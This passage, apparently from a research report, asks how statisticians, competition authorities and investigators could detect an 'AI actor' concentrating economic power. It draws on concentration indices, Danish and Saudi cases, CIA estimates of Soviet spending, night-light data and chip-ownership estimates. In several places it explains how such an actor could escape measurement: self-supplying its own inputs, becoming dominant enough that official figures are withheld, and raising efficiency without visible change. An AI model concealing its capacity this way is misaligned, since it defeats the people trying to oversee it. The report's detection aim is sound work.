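Few companies published the data needed to calculate value added, so De Grauwe and Camerman assumed that it was 25% of sales for industrial companies and 35% for service companies. On this assumption, the energy trader Enron, which counted the full value of its trades as revenue, had value added of $25 billion and ranked as the world's 77th-largest economy. Fixed ratios would also be wrong for AI companies. At 35% of revenue, Anthropic's value added in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $6 billion, nearly twice the earlier estimate.

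The two economists also warn that size and power are far from perfectly correlated. Even value added is a poor guide to an AI actor's power, because transfer prices and leases can change it so much.

### A century of American companies

Data on shares of corporate assets go back much further. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tables that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has compiled from company tax returns since 1918. Since the early 1930s, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 0.1% of corporations has risen from 47% to 88%, and the share held by the largest 1% has risen from 70% to 97%.

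These data have two advantages for finding an AI actor. First, the IRS counts a parent company and its subsidiaries as one company if they file a joint tax return. A parent can file jointly with subsidiaries of which it owns at least 80%, and most groups that qualify do so. Second, the IRS assigns the whole company to a single industry, whereas the American census's concentration figures divide a company's establishments among industries. An actor that owned power plants, chip factories and data centres would therefore appear as one company in one industry.

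But the largest 0.1% included about 5,800 companies in 2010, when the United States had 5.8 million corporations. Suppose one of these companies increased its share of all corporate assets from 1% to 30% by taking over others in the group. The group's share would still be 88%. An HHI would jump, but Kwon and colleagues couldn't calculate one, because it requires the size of every company and the IRS keeps individual returns confidential.

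An actor that grew by building new capital would be easier to notice. The share of the largest 0.1% of corporations rose by an average of about half a percentage point a year, so an increase of several points in one year would be very unusual. But the share had already reached 88%, so it can't rise much further, and self-built machines valued at cost might add little to the actor's recorded assets.

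### The largest producer disappears

Market shares usually cover only what companies sell. Suppose three chipmakers produce 40, 30 and 30 million chips a year, and the largest uses all of its chips in its own data centres. Market shares would then show two companies with half of the sales each and omit the largest producer. In the table, the other two always sell 30 million chips each.

| Largest chipmaker, million chips | Its share of production | Its share of the market | HHI of production | HHI of the market |
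|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 40, sells 40 | 40% | 40% | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Makes 40, sells 4 | 40% | 6% | 3,400 | 4,430 |
| Makes 40, sells none | 40% | 0% | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Makes 400, sells none | 87% | 0% | 7,650 | 5,000 |

When the largest of the three chipmakers stops selling, the market's HHI rises, which might lead a competition authority to investigate the other two. If the largest then expands tenfold while still selling nothing, the HHI doesn't change. An actor that sold only a tenth of its chips would look like a minor competitor.

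Competition authorities can count what a company makes for its own use when they measure concentration, and sometimes do if the company could easily start selling to outsiders. But they need production figures from the company, and commercial market trackers often have only sales figures.

Market-share figures for AI chips may already leave out chips that companies design for their own use. Akimitsu cites estimates that one company, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Google provide roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing. The two figures use different units and dates, but they are hard to reconcile unless the 86% leaves out many of Google's chips.

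### Which parts of the AI industry are concentrated?

Akimitsu calculated or collected an HHI for each step in the supply chain, mostly using data for 2025.

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
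| The most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Developing and hosting AI models are the least concentrated steps in the supply chain, although public debate focuses on the companies that do this work. Suppliers further up the chain are much harder to replace.

The figure for AI models is weak evidence, however, because it comes from OpenRouter, the service for developers that Korinek and McKelvey used for their price data. It excludes people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude directly, and Chinese open models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July 2026. The cloud figure uses rental revenue as a substitute for installed computing, so it leaves out the computing that cloud companies keep for themselves.

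The result also depends on what counts as one actor. Based on the number of leading models each developer released, the HHI was about 490 in 2025. If all the developers in a country count as one, the index is above 5,000, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The higher figure would apply if the AI actor were a state that could direct its country's AI companies.

Akimitsu uses gallium as an example of an input that is cheap but hard to replace. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would make the chip only 0.1% more expensive, but a factory without it can't make the chip. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The supplier of such an input would rank very low by sales, but an HHI for gallium reveals it immediately.

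High concentration doesn't guarantee lasting power, though. Gallium is a by-product of processing common aluminium ores, so other countries could build their own refineries. The Dutch government can stop ASML from exporting its machines.

A more serious problem is that an AI actor may not need to dominate any market. Suppose it makes a quarter of the world's chips, memory, servers and power equipment. If it sold all of its output, it would add only 625 points to the HHI of each market, and none of the four markets would be highly concentrated if the other suppliers were small. Yet the actor might be able to supply its own data centres without buying from anyone. Measures like the HHI can't detect this self-sufficiency because they cover one market at a time.

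### Counting links between organisations

A map of who supplies whom could reveal an actor that operates at several steps of a supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues published a dataset of such links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026). They searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 developers of AI models, and used an AI model to extract every relationship described in more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations.

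An investigator would find a different leading company with each of three measures. Google had the most links, Nvidia could reach the most organisations within two steps, and TSMC ranked furthest upstream.

Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI from each company's share of links. Converted to the usual scale, it was 200 for the whole network, 360 for AI models and 540 for computing and hardware. These values are far lower than Akimitsu's, but they are based on relationships rather than revenue, so a $10 billion chip contract counts no more than a small trial project. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give a higher figure. Despite these low values, they call the network highly concentrated because the top 10% of companies have 80% of the links.

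The list of links is probably more useful than the index. It includes investments and supply contracts, which can give one company influence over another without ownership. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed every detail of 45. Most of the other five failed only because the source was no longer accessible. But about 80% of the links appear in only one document, and private deals are missing.

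An actor would also gradually disappear from the supply network as it became self-sufficient. If it bought a supplier, the two would become a single point in the network. If it replaced a supplier with its own factory, that link would end without a new one forming.

### Why official tables can leave out a dominant company

Statistical offices have more complete data on companies than any market tracker, but they promise to keep each company's answers confidential. They therefore withhold any total that readers could use to work out what one company reported. They usually worry most about the second-largest company, which can subtract its own sales from the total to estimate the largest company's.

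| Industry sales, $ million | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI actor | 40 | 850 |
| Largest competitor | 30 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,000** |
| Competitor's estimate of the actor's sales | 70 | 900 |
| Error in the estimate | 75% | 6% |

If the office requires an error of at least 10%, it publishes the total in year 1 but withholds it in year 5. Some offices use a simpler rule and withhold any total in which the largest company's share exceeds a fixed limit. A limit of 80% gives the same result here.

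Hiding one number often isn't enough. If the office publishes sales for all manufacturing and for every other manufacturing industry, readers can find the missing figure by subtraction. The office then has to withhold a second industry's figure or merge two industries into one.

An actor can therefore remove itself from the published tables by becoming dominant. A newly missing figure in a fast-growing industry would be only a weak clue, because statistical offices also withhold figures for industries with only a few small companies, or to protect another number in the same table. Offices may also stop publishing whole tables. Kwon and colleagues report that the IRS did this with its company-size tables for individual sectors after 2013 because of new privacy guidelines.

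### What statisticians can see inside the office

The office's own staff can still see the withheld figures. They also have a business register, a list of the country's businesses that usually gives each one's industry, size and owner. If one company controls another, normally by holding more than half of the votes, the register lists both in the same enterprise group. An official could use these groups to total the value added by an AI actor's power company, chip factory and data centres, even if they had different names and filed separate returns.

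Registers are less useful across borders. Eurostat runs one that links multinational groups across Europe, but no equivalent covers the whole world. Registers also record ownership, so they would miss most of the control Anthropic has over the data centres it leases.

Several other countries, including the Netherlands and Canada, have teams like Ireland's Large Cases Unit. These teams compare what a group reports in different surveys and ask about planned reorganisations before they distort the figures. If an AI actor's factories used ten times as much electricity as before but reported the same investment, these statisticians would be among the first able to notice.

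Statisticians who identified the actor might not be able to warn anyone. In the United States and the European Union, the law generally allows statistical offices to use companies' returns only for statistics, so an official couldn't simply send the actor's file to the competition authority. In 2016, the same restriction prevented Ireland's statisticians from naming the companies behind the jump in the country's GDP.

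### Novo Nordisk and Danish GDP

Denmark's official figures clearly show the weight of one company, Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. *Productivity Shocks to the Pharmaceutical Sector and the Danish Economy* (Komatsuzaki, 2024), a study for the IMF, reports that Novo's sales rose from 1% of Danish GDP in the early 1990s to 8.3% in 2023. That ratio has the flaw that De Grauwe and Camerman criticised, but value added in the industry that Novo dominates has risen similarly. The national statistical office, Danmarks Statistik, reports in *Medicinalindustri drivkraft bag høj BNP-vækst* (2026) that the pharmaceutical industry produced 272 billion of Denmark's 3,119 billion kroner of GDP in 2025, or almost 9%.

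The office also publishes figures for the economy without the industry.

| Denmark | Whole economy | Without pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in value added, 2019–2025 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2022–2025 | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Growth in employment, 2019–2025 | 8.0% | about the same |

The industry accounts for about half of the growth in value added but has had almost no effect on employment. Jonas Dan Petersen of Danmarks Statistik told the NZ Herald that GDP is therefore not a "good signal" of Denmark's business cycle, which is why the additional figures are useful. An AI actor might similarly increase value added with little effect on employment.

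The industry's contribution has been easier to measure than growth itself. The office initially estimated growth of 1.9% for 2023, all of it from pharmaceuticals, and Petersen said that subtracting the industry left "a big zero", according to Zawya's *Danish economy gets boost from weight loss drug maker*. In 2025 the office cut that estimate to around 0.5%. Nielsen, in *Large revisions to Denmark's economic growth*, attributes that year's revisions mainly to revised price indices. By June 2026 the estimate was up to 1.1%, with pharmaceuticals contributing 2.0 percentage points, so the rest of the economy had shrunk.

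The figures are also published fairly quickly. On 20 November, seven weeks after the quarter ended, B.T.'s *Dansk økonomi voksede en smule i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported third-quarter growth of 0.8%, along with a bank economist's comment that much of it came from pharmaceuticals. But early estimates can be well off. Danmarks Statistik's *Solid fremgang i dansk økonomi i 2. kvartal* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 0.9%, three times the previous estimate.

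Novo is easy to see because it sells its drugs to outsiders, so the accounts record them at market prices. Much of its production takes place abroad, but Danish statisticians follow the ownership rule that their American counterparts declined to adopt, so they count drugs that foreign contractors make for Novo as Danish exports. Komatsuzaki reports that Danish companies' exports of goods that never enter Denmark have grown from about 1% to about 10% of GDP since 2007. As in Ireland, some of the recorded growth therefore comes from factories in other countries. Bloomberg's *Danish Central Bank Raises GDP Forecasts Through 2025 on Pharma* (2023) reports that the central bank was already hinting at this.

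Denmark's small size also makes a big difference. The industry's value added in 2025 was roughly $40 billion, which would be little more than 0.1% of American GDP. In Denmark, one company can change the national outlook. Pringle (2026), in *U.S. demand for Novo Nordisk's weight loss drugs is so huge*, reports that the central bank doubled its growth forecast in September 2026, mainly because of Novo's American business.

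Novo's main business falls within one industry, so statisticians can show its effect by excluding that industry, without naming the company. Because Novo is listed and publishes its accounts, the industry total also reveals little that investors don't already know. An AI actor could be spread over several industries, so excluding any one of them would remove only part of it. Danmarks Nationalbank's *The increasing importance of the largest companies* avoids this problem by tracking the 25 largest companies, whatever their industry. Their value added is rising relative to GDP, while their share of employment is falling.

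### Saudi Aramco's bond prospectus

Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, is much larger relative to its country than Novo, but for decades outsiders didn't know how much money it made. The Saudi national accounts included figures for the oil sector but not the company's profits, and the government had no outside shareholders to report to.

This changed in April 2019, when Aramco had to publish a prospectus to sell bonds to international investors. It gave the company's 2018 profit as $111 billion, nearly twice Apple's. That was well over a tenth of Saudi GDP, and here the comparison with GDP is fair because profit is part of value added.

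Aramco's accounts, much like Anthropic's, became public because the company wanted outsiders' money. Before 2019, outsiders estimating the size of Aramco's business had to start with the number of barrels it produced. An AI actor that paid for its own expansion would not need to publish a prospectus.

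## How did outsiders measure economies whose prices they could not trust?

Outsiders estimating Aramco's profits knew what a barrel of oil sold for, but they had no price they could trust for most Soviet products. The Soviet state owned nearly all the country's factories and set nearly all its prices, so it is the most complete precedent for an AI actor that makes its own inputs and keeps its output. Western economists and intelligence agencies spent about four decades trying to measure the Soviet economy.

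### What Soviet national income covered

The official Soviet measure, net material product, covered goods and the services that helped to make or deliver them, such as freight transport and shops. It left out most other services, including schools, hospitals and the army, and it deducted depreciation. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) puts the official defence budget for 1980 at 3.8% of net material product but 2.8% of national income on the Western definition, so the Soviet measure must have been about a quarter smaller than the Western one.

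Western economists could add the missing services, but the prices were harder to correct. Planners typically set prices by adding a margin to the average cost of production and left them unchanged for years, so shortages led to queues instead of higher prices. Marxist theory attributed all value to labour, so for a long time costs excluded any charge for using capital or land. The government also put a heavy "turnover tax" on many consumer goods and subsidised other products. A ruble's worth of shirts and a ruble's worth of coal could therefore take very different amounts of labour and equipment to produce.

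### Bergson's adjusted rubles

The Harvard economist Abram Bergson developed the standard remedy, valuing each product at "adjusted factor cost", an estimate of the cost of the labour, capital and land used to make it. Bergson (1972), in *The Comparative National Income of the USSR and the United States*, did this mainly by subtracting the turnover tax from official prices and adding subsidies.

| Billion rubles | Consumer goods | Machines | Total |
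|---|---|---|---|
| Value at official prices | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Turnover tax | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Subsidies | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| **Value at adjusted factor cost** | **60** | **60** | **120** |

In the example, machines make up a third of output at official prices and half at adjusted prices, although the quantities are the same. The actual corrections for the Soviet Union in 1955 were smaller. They reduced gross national product (GNP, an older name for gross national income) from 1,143 billion rubles to 932 billion. They also lowered household consumption's share of GNP from 58% to 51% and raised investment's share from 22% to 26%.

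Bergson admitted that even adjusted rubles were "rather remote" from the costs that economic theory calls for. Fuller versions of the method also replaced factories' reported profits with a uniform interest charge on capital and added rent for land. Pfouts and Rosefielde (1995) argued in *Neoclassical Norms and the Valuation of National Product in the Soviet Union* that even these steps could not reliably show how much of one product the economy would have to give up to make more of another. In their view, the adjusted figures did not even deserve to be called second-best.

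Like sum-of-costs valuation, the method needs some payments that reflect real scarcity. Bergson could use civilian wages. According to Harrison, Soviet firms after the war had to pay civilian workers enough to keep them, whereas the army could pay much less because conscripts feared the penalties for desertion. An AI actor with hardly any employees would pay too little in wages for an outsider to base a valuation on.

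### Rubles or dollars?

Bergson also compared the Soviet and American economies by valuing both countries' output first in rubles and then in dollars. He relied on the Sears, Roebuck mail-order catalogue for the dollar prices of many household goods.

| Soviet output in 1955 as a share of American output | At official ruble prices | At dollar prices |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | 52% | 116% |
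| Defence | 50% | 79% |
| Investment | 39% | 51% |
| Household consumption | 20% | 27% |
| **GNP** | **26%** | **45%** |

The Soviet economy was a quarter the size of the American one at Soviet prices and nearly half its size at American prices, and both figures are valid. Countries tend to produce more of whatever is cheap for them, so each economy looks bigger at the other's prices. The Soviet Union employed many doctors and teachers on low pay, for example, and their work was worth far more at American salaries.

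An AI actor would pose the same problem in a more extreme form. If it had abundant computing power, its output would look enormous when valued at the prices outsiders pay for computing, but modest when valued at the actor's own low cost for an additional hour of computing.

### Counting missiles

The Soviet government published only one figure a year for its defence spending. In the 1970s and early 1980s it was always between 17 and 18 billion rubles, which Harrison calls "a transparent lie". The government could change that figure at will, so the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) largely ignored it and built its own total from physical items:

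spending = sum of (number of each item × cost of each item)

Analysts counted missiles, ships, aircraft and troops and estimated the total cost of buying, staffing and maintaining them. The CIA did this in dollars to compare Soviet and American forces, and in rubles to estimate the burden on the Soviet economy. For 1983 it calculated that Soviet defence would have cost $235 billion at American prices, 15% more than the United States spent.

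Satellites helped with the counting. But they could not photograph the inside of a factory or estimate a price, as the RAND economist Becker told a congressional committee in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (1980).

In May 1976 the CIA announced that its ruble figures had been much too low. The table's numbers come from *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a retrospective by Noren, one of the agency's economists.

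| CIA estimate, in 1970 rubles | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending in 1970 | 29 billion | 40–50 billion |
| Defence spending in 1975 | 34 billion | 55–60 billion |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | under 8% | 11–13% |

People generally described the increase in the CIA's ruble estimate of Soviet defense spending as a doubling, but the 1975 figure rose by 62% to 76%. New information about ruble prices and costs accounted for about 90% of the increase, or all but 2 or 3 billion of the extra 21 to 26 billion rubles for 1975. The CIA barely changed its dollar estimates or its view of the size of the Soviet forces, but it now thought the Soviet Union was giving up much more to have those forces.

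The old figures had contained a warning sign. CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes a "GNP paradox" in which defence seemed to take a similar share of GNP in the Soviet Union and the United States, even though the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and its military programmes were at least as large. Measured at a single set of prices, the Soviet share should have been at least twice as high. Weapons may have been cheap in rubles compared with other goods, which would explain part of the gap. The revision suggests that much of the rest arose because analysts had assumed the wrong ruble prices.

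Becker reports that hawks took the new share as a sign that the Soviet Union was determined to achieve military superiority, while Congressman Les Aspin thought the country would now find it much harder to expand its forces.

### Were the new estimates right?

Some critics doubted that prices explained the whole revision. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a Business Week article, pointed out that the CIA had also doubled the share of defence spending that went on weapons and construction, to 40%. This raised the 1975 estimate for that category from about 7 billion rubles (a fifth of the old total) to about 23 billion (two-fifths of the new one). If the CIA had been right about the quantity and quality of the weapons, its prices must have been wrong by a factor of more than three. Such an error is possible for goods that nobody sells on a market, but critics understandably suspected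 that the CIA had also revised its view of the weapons themselves.

The CIA then made a mistake in the other direction. Until 1982 it kept reporting that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4–5% a year, but a reassessment showed that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1975. Noren, who generally defends the estimates, says the agency "missed the boat". Officials in the Defense Department and at the top of the CIA resisted the finding when it was announced in 1983, because the United States was in the middle of its own military build-up. By 1986 the agencies had moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. They had taken eight or nine years to notice a change in the rival they watched most closely. If it took eight years to detect an AI actor that doubled its capacity every year, that capacity would have grown 256-fold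 by then.

The defence share for the early 1970s also kept rising long after the period had ended.

| When the CIA made the estimate | Defence as a share of Soviet GNP in the early 1970s |
|---|---|
| Before 1976 | under 8% |
| 1976 | 11–13% |
| 1986, with the Defense Intelligence Agency | 12–14% |
| Late 1980s, at 1982 prices | 14–16% |

Soviet officials did little to settle the matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that the defence minister still put military spending at 3% of GNP in March 1989, and that Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9% in May. Harrison later examined a 1982 Soviet document with a much higher spending figure than any Western estimate, but he could not be sure it was authentic.

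Others thought the CIA's figures were too high. In *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, Holzman (1994) describes a congressional review that had "serious reservations" about some of the methods. He thinks the reviewers were too lenient, and argues that exaggerated estimates led the United States to spend $500 billion to $800 billion more on defence between 1979 and 1988 than it needed to. A false alarm about an AI actor could also lead to unnecessary spending.

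Becker defends adding up prices despite the trouble they caused. He argues that an analyst cannot add missiles to tanks without giving each a weight, and that alternatives to money, such as "firepower", are more subjective. He also warns that yearly spending measures additions to a force, not the force itself, so totals over a decade are a better guide to military strength. The same applies to economic power, which depends on the stock of machines an actor already has.

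Physical data didn't prevent bad forecasts, either. In 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s at no more than 600 million tonnes a year, but it reached 624 million in 1987. Noren says the CIA had underestimated the country's reserves and how willing planners were to move resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. Outsiders can underestimate how quickly an actor that owns a whole economy can redirect it.

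### Light seen from space

Economists now have a measure that no government has to supply. Satellites record how brightly each part of the world shines at night, and places usually get brighter as they produce and consume more. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, combined this with official figures:

estimated growth = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

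The weight w depends on how good the official accounts are. Henderson and colleagues found that it should be roughly a half for countries with poor accounts. If such a country reports growth of 6% and its lights imply 2%, the best estimate is about 4%. The researchers' estimates differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year. Lights improve the estimate very little for countries with good accounts.

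Combining the two sources helps because their errors have different causes. If each has a typical error of 3 points and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 2.1 points (3 ÷ √2). Henderson and colleagues explicitly assume that the errors are unrelated. That assumption would fail if one actor could influence both sources, for example by compiling the accounts and also choosing which of its sites to light.

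In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) looked for exaggeration by comparing lights with reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He used Freedom House's ratings of political freedom to separate democracies from autocracies. Suppose democracies typically report GDP growth of 3% when lights grow by 10%. If autocracies report 4% for the same increase in light, either their growth produces less light or their governments exaggerate it.

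His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of true growth of 2% being reported as 2.7%. If that continued for all 21 years of the study, official figures would show total growth of 75% for an economy that had grown by 52%.

Autocracies differ from democracies in other ways that could explain the gap. A country that grows by pumping more oil may not get much brighter, and one that is connecting villages to the grid may brighten faster than it grows. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2018), tested economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, and found that none of them explained the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate,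 such as before elections or in years of low growth, which is hard to explain by geography or industry. But the 35% is an average, so it can't show that any particular country lied.

In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocratic governments inflate public investment and government consumption but avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries can check. Machines that an AI actor built for itself would be as hard to check as that spending, though the actor would more likely understate them.

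Satellite images of night-time lights would be a poor way to detect an AI actor concentrating economic power. Robots can work in the dark, and a windowless data centre may look dimmer from space than a car park that uses a tiny fraction of the electricity.

### What could outsiders see of an AI actor?

Some of an AI actor's capacity would be about as hard to hide as a Soviet shipyard.

| Visible from outside | What it suggests | What it leaves unknown |
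|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Where the actor is expanding, and how fast | Which machines are inside, and how many are running |
| Power lines and substations | The most electricity the site can take from the grid | Power generated on site, and how much work the chips do with it |
| Cooling equipment | The most heat the site can get rid of, and so roughly how much power it can use | Which programs produce the heat |

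Efficiency is the biggest gap. If an actor installs chips that do twice as much computing per unit of electricity, and its new software needs a third as much computing for each task, the site can do six times as much work with the same building, power lines and cooling. A Soviet tank factory could also become more productive, but a sixfold gain would have meant many more tanks leaving the factory, while an AI actor's output might travel over a cable or never leave the site.

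To compare an actor with its rivals, investigators would also need prices. They could follow the CIA's dollar method and estimate what outsiders would pay to build the same capacity. This avoids relying on the actor's own transfer prices, and it doesn't treat a machine as worthless just because the actor built it cheaply. But Becker reports that the CIA had trouble pricing some American weapons in rubles because the Soviet Union could not have made them, so their ruble cost was in effect infinite. Outsiders might be just as unable to build an advanced AI actor's machines. Investigators would then have to price an outside product that does the same job, if one exists.

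The purpose of production is harder to observe than its size. Harrison notes that the same Soviet plants often made both industrial machinery and weapons, and that cars, fuel and building materials could go to households, factories or the army. Counting such a plant's output did not show who would get it. A data centre is even more flexible, because its owner can switch it from serving customers to designing new machines within minutes, without moving anything a satellite could photograph.

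## What could be counted or reported instead?

An analyst could count an AI actor's chips, as the CIA counted Soviet missiles. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and sellers have a record of every sale. Researchers have also suggested tracking electricity use, robots and the amount of work AI does. Governments could require companies to report some of these figures.

### Who owns the chips?

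Nvidia and its largest customers know how many chips each customer has bought, but they rarely publish the numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them. It works out how many chips the makers sold, mainly from their revenue and average prices, then divides the total among owners. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated each customer's share.

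Epoch AI compares these shares with each company's total investment and adjusts any that look wrong. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13%, because at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom.

Large customers also get more chips for their money. If customers with half of the market get a 10% discount, each dollar they spend buys about 6% more than the average price implies:

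(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.06

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn values and reports the median result with a range.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. None of the other three owned more than Google, so the HHI for ownership was below 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration.

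Estimates of computing power can be wrong by more than the amount an entire AI lab uses. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated its estimate of the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. SpaceXAI, the AI lab inside SpaceX, was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The method also depends on sales. If an AI actor made chips in its own factory and kept them, no seller would report any revenue from them.

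### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in Epoch AI's ownership figures because they rent almost all their computing, and Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, so it may count a data centre that belongs partly to outside investors as entirely the technology company's. Its separate estimates of who uses the chips differ greatly from its ownership figures.

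| AI lab | Computing used at the end of 2025, million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's AI computing depends on how long new chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, which makes the labs' share 38%. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and the share is 51%. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which are dedicated AI developers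 rather than divisions of an advertising or cloud business, together used between 20% and 30%.

Epoch AI can estimate chip holdings much more precisely for a listed company with a single business than for a lab inside a conglomerate. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in a securities filing that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and it has since published its power capacity every quarter. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave held the equivalent of 811,000 to 866,000 H100s at the end of 2025. As a check, it calculated that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion from its chips that year, close to the actual $5.1 billion. Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips, so Epoch AI's highest estimate for Google DeepMind is 2.5 times its lowest, and outsiders wouldn't notice if Google moved a million chips from customers to its own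 research.

The evidence on Anthropic is also thin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing that year. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips, or added most of its capacity late in the year.

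Computing use would probably reveal a concentration of power earlier than GDP would. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's computing between them and quadruple their computing each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. But the data would have to come out faster. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, and by then a lab that kept quadrupling its computing every year would have had 2.6 times as much.

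### The same chips can do more work

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's top speed, not how much useful work its owner gets from it. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates assumed that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds a year. Suppose an actor has 5% of the world's computing but its algorithms are a year ahead of everyone else's. Its chips can train as much as 15% of today's total could with ordinary algorithms, which gives it about 14% of the world's effective capacity:

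(5 × 3) ÷ (5 × 3 + 95) ≈ 14%

Chip counts would still show 5%. Benchmark scores reveal better algorithms only if the actor releases its models or lets outsiders test them.

### Electricity

Because statisticians already measure national electricity output well, Coyle and Poquiz suggest using its growth as an indicator of AI use. In the forecasts they collected, the power demand of American data centres grows by 7% to 18% a year until 2030.

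National totals are too broad to reveal one actor. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Running that capacity all year takes 16.6 terawatt-hours, which is about 0.4% of US electricity generation and less than a cold winter could change national demand.

The electricity meter at an individual site is much more useful. Utilities read large customers' meters continuously, and developers have to request a grid connection years before a new data centre opens. Since 2024 the EU has also required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, though it publishes only totals. Investigators would still have to find out whose work each site was doing, because the building's owner may not deal directly with the AI lab, as at Lake Mariner.

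The meter also wouldn't detect an upgrade to more efficient chips. By Epoch AI's figures, replacing H100 chips with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would give a site 76% more computing power for the same electricity.

### Robots and self-built machines

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. It collects the figures from robot manufacturers and publishes them by country and industry about nine months after the year ends. A small arm that packs chocolates counts the same as one that lifts car bodies, and the totals don't show who owns the robots.

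Robots that a company builds for itself are easy to miss. Amazon, which makes warehouse robots for its own use, announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million. Most of them are wheeled machines that carry shelves, so they don't meet the usual definition of an industrial robot. Outsiders know the total because Amazon chose to publish it.

The growth rate of the capital that an actor builds for itself would be a better indicator, because Davidson's one-company scenario depends mainly on it. One way to define it is:

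self-built growth = (machines built for own use − machines scrapped) ÷ machines at the start of the year

Suppose an actor starts the year with 1,000 machines, builds 300 for itself, buys another 300 and scraps 100. Its stock grows by 50%, a rate that would double it every 1.7 years. Without the purchases it would have grown by 20%, doubling every 3.8 years. If the two rates moved closer together over several years, the actor would be learning to expand without outside suppliers.

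This number would let governments detect a concentration of economic power early and identify the actor directly, but only the actor's own records contain it. An inspector could compare the reported machines with factory floor space and electricity use. No company seems to publish such a figure today, and no official survey collects it in this form.

### What statistical offices are working on

Coyle and Poquiz end their paper with a table of what AI makes hard to measure and what data might help. These entries are the most relevant to an AI actor.

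| What is hard to measure | Possible indicators | Use in detecting an AI actor |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used across borders | Tables tracing inputs between countries and industries | Could link foreign data centres to the economies they serve |
| The value of data | Standard prices on data exchanges; questions in business surveys | Could value training data that a company keeps |
| AI agents doing the work of staff | Registers of AI businesses; surveys of time and technology use | Could show which companies run on AI |
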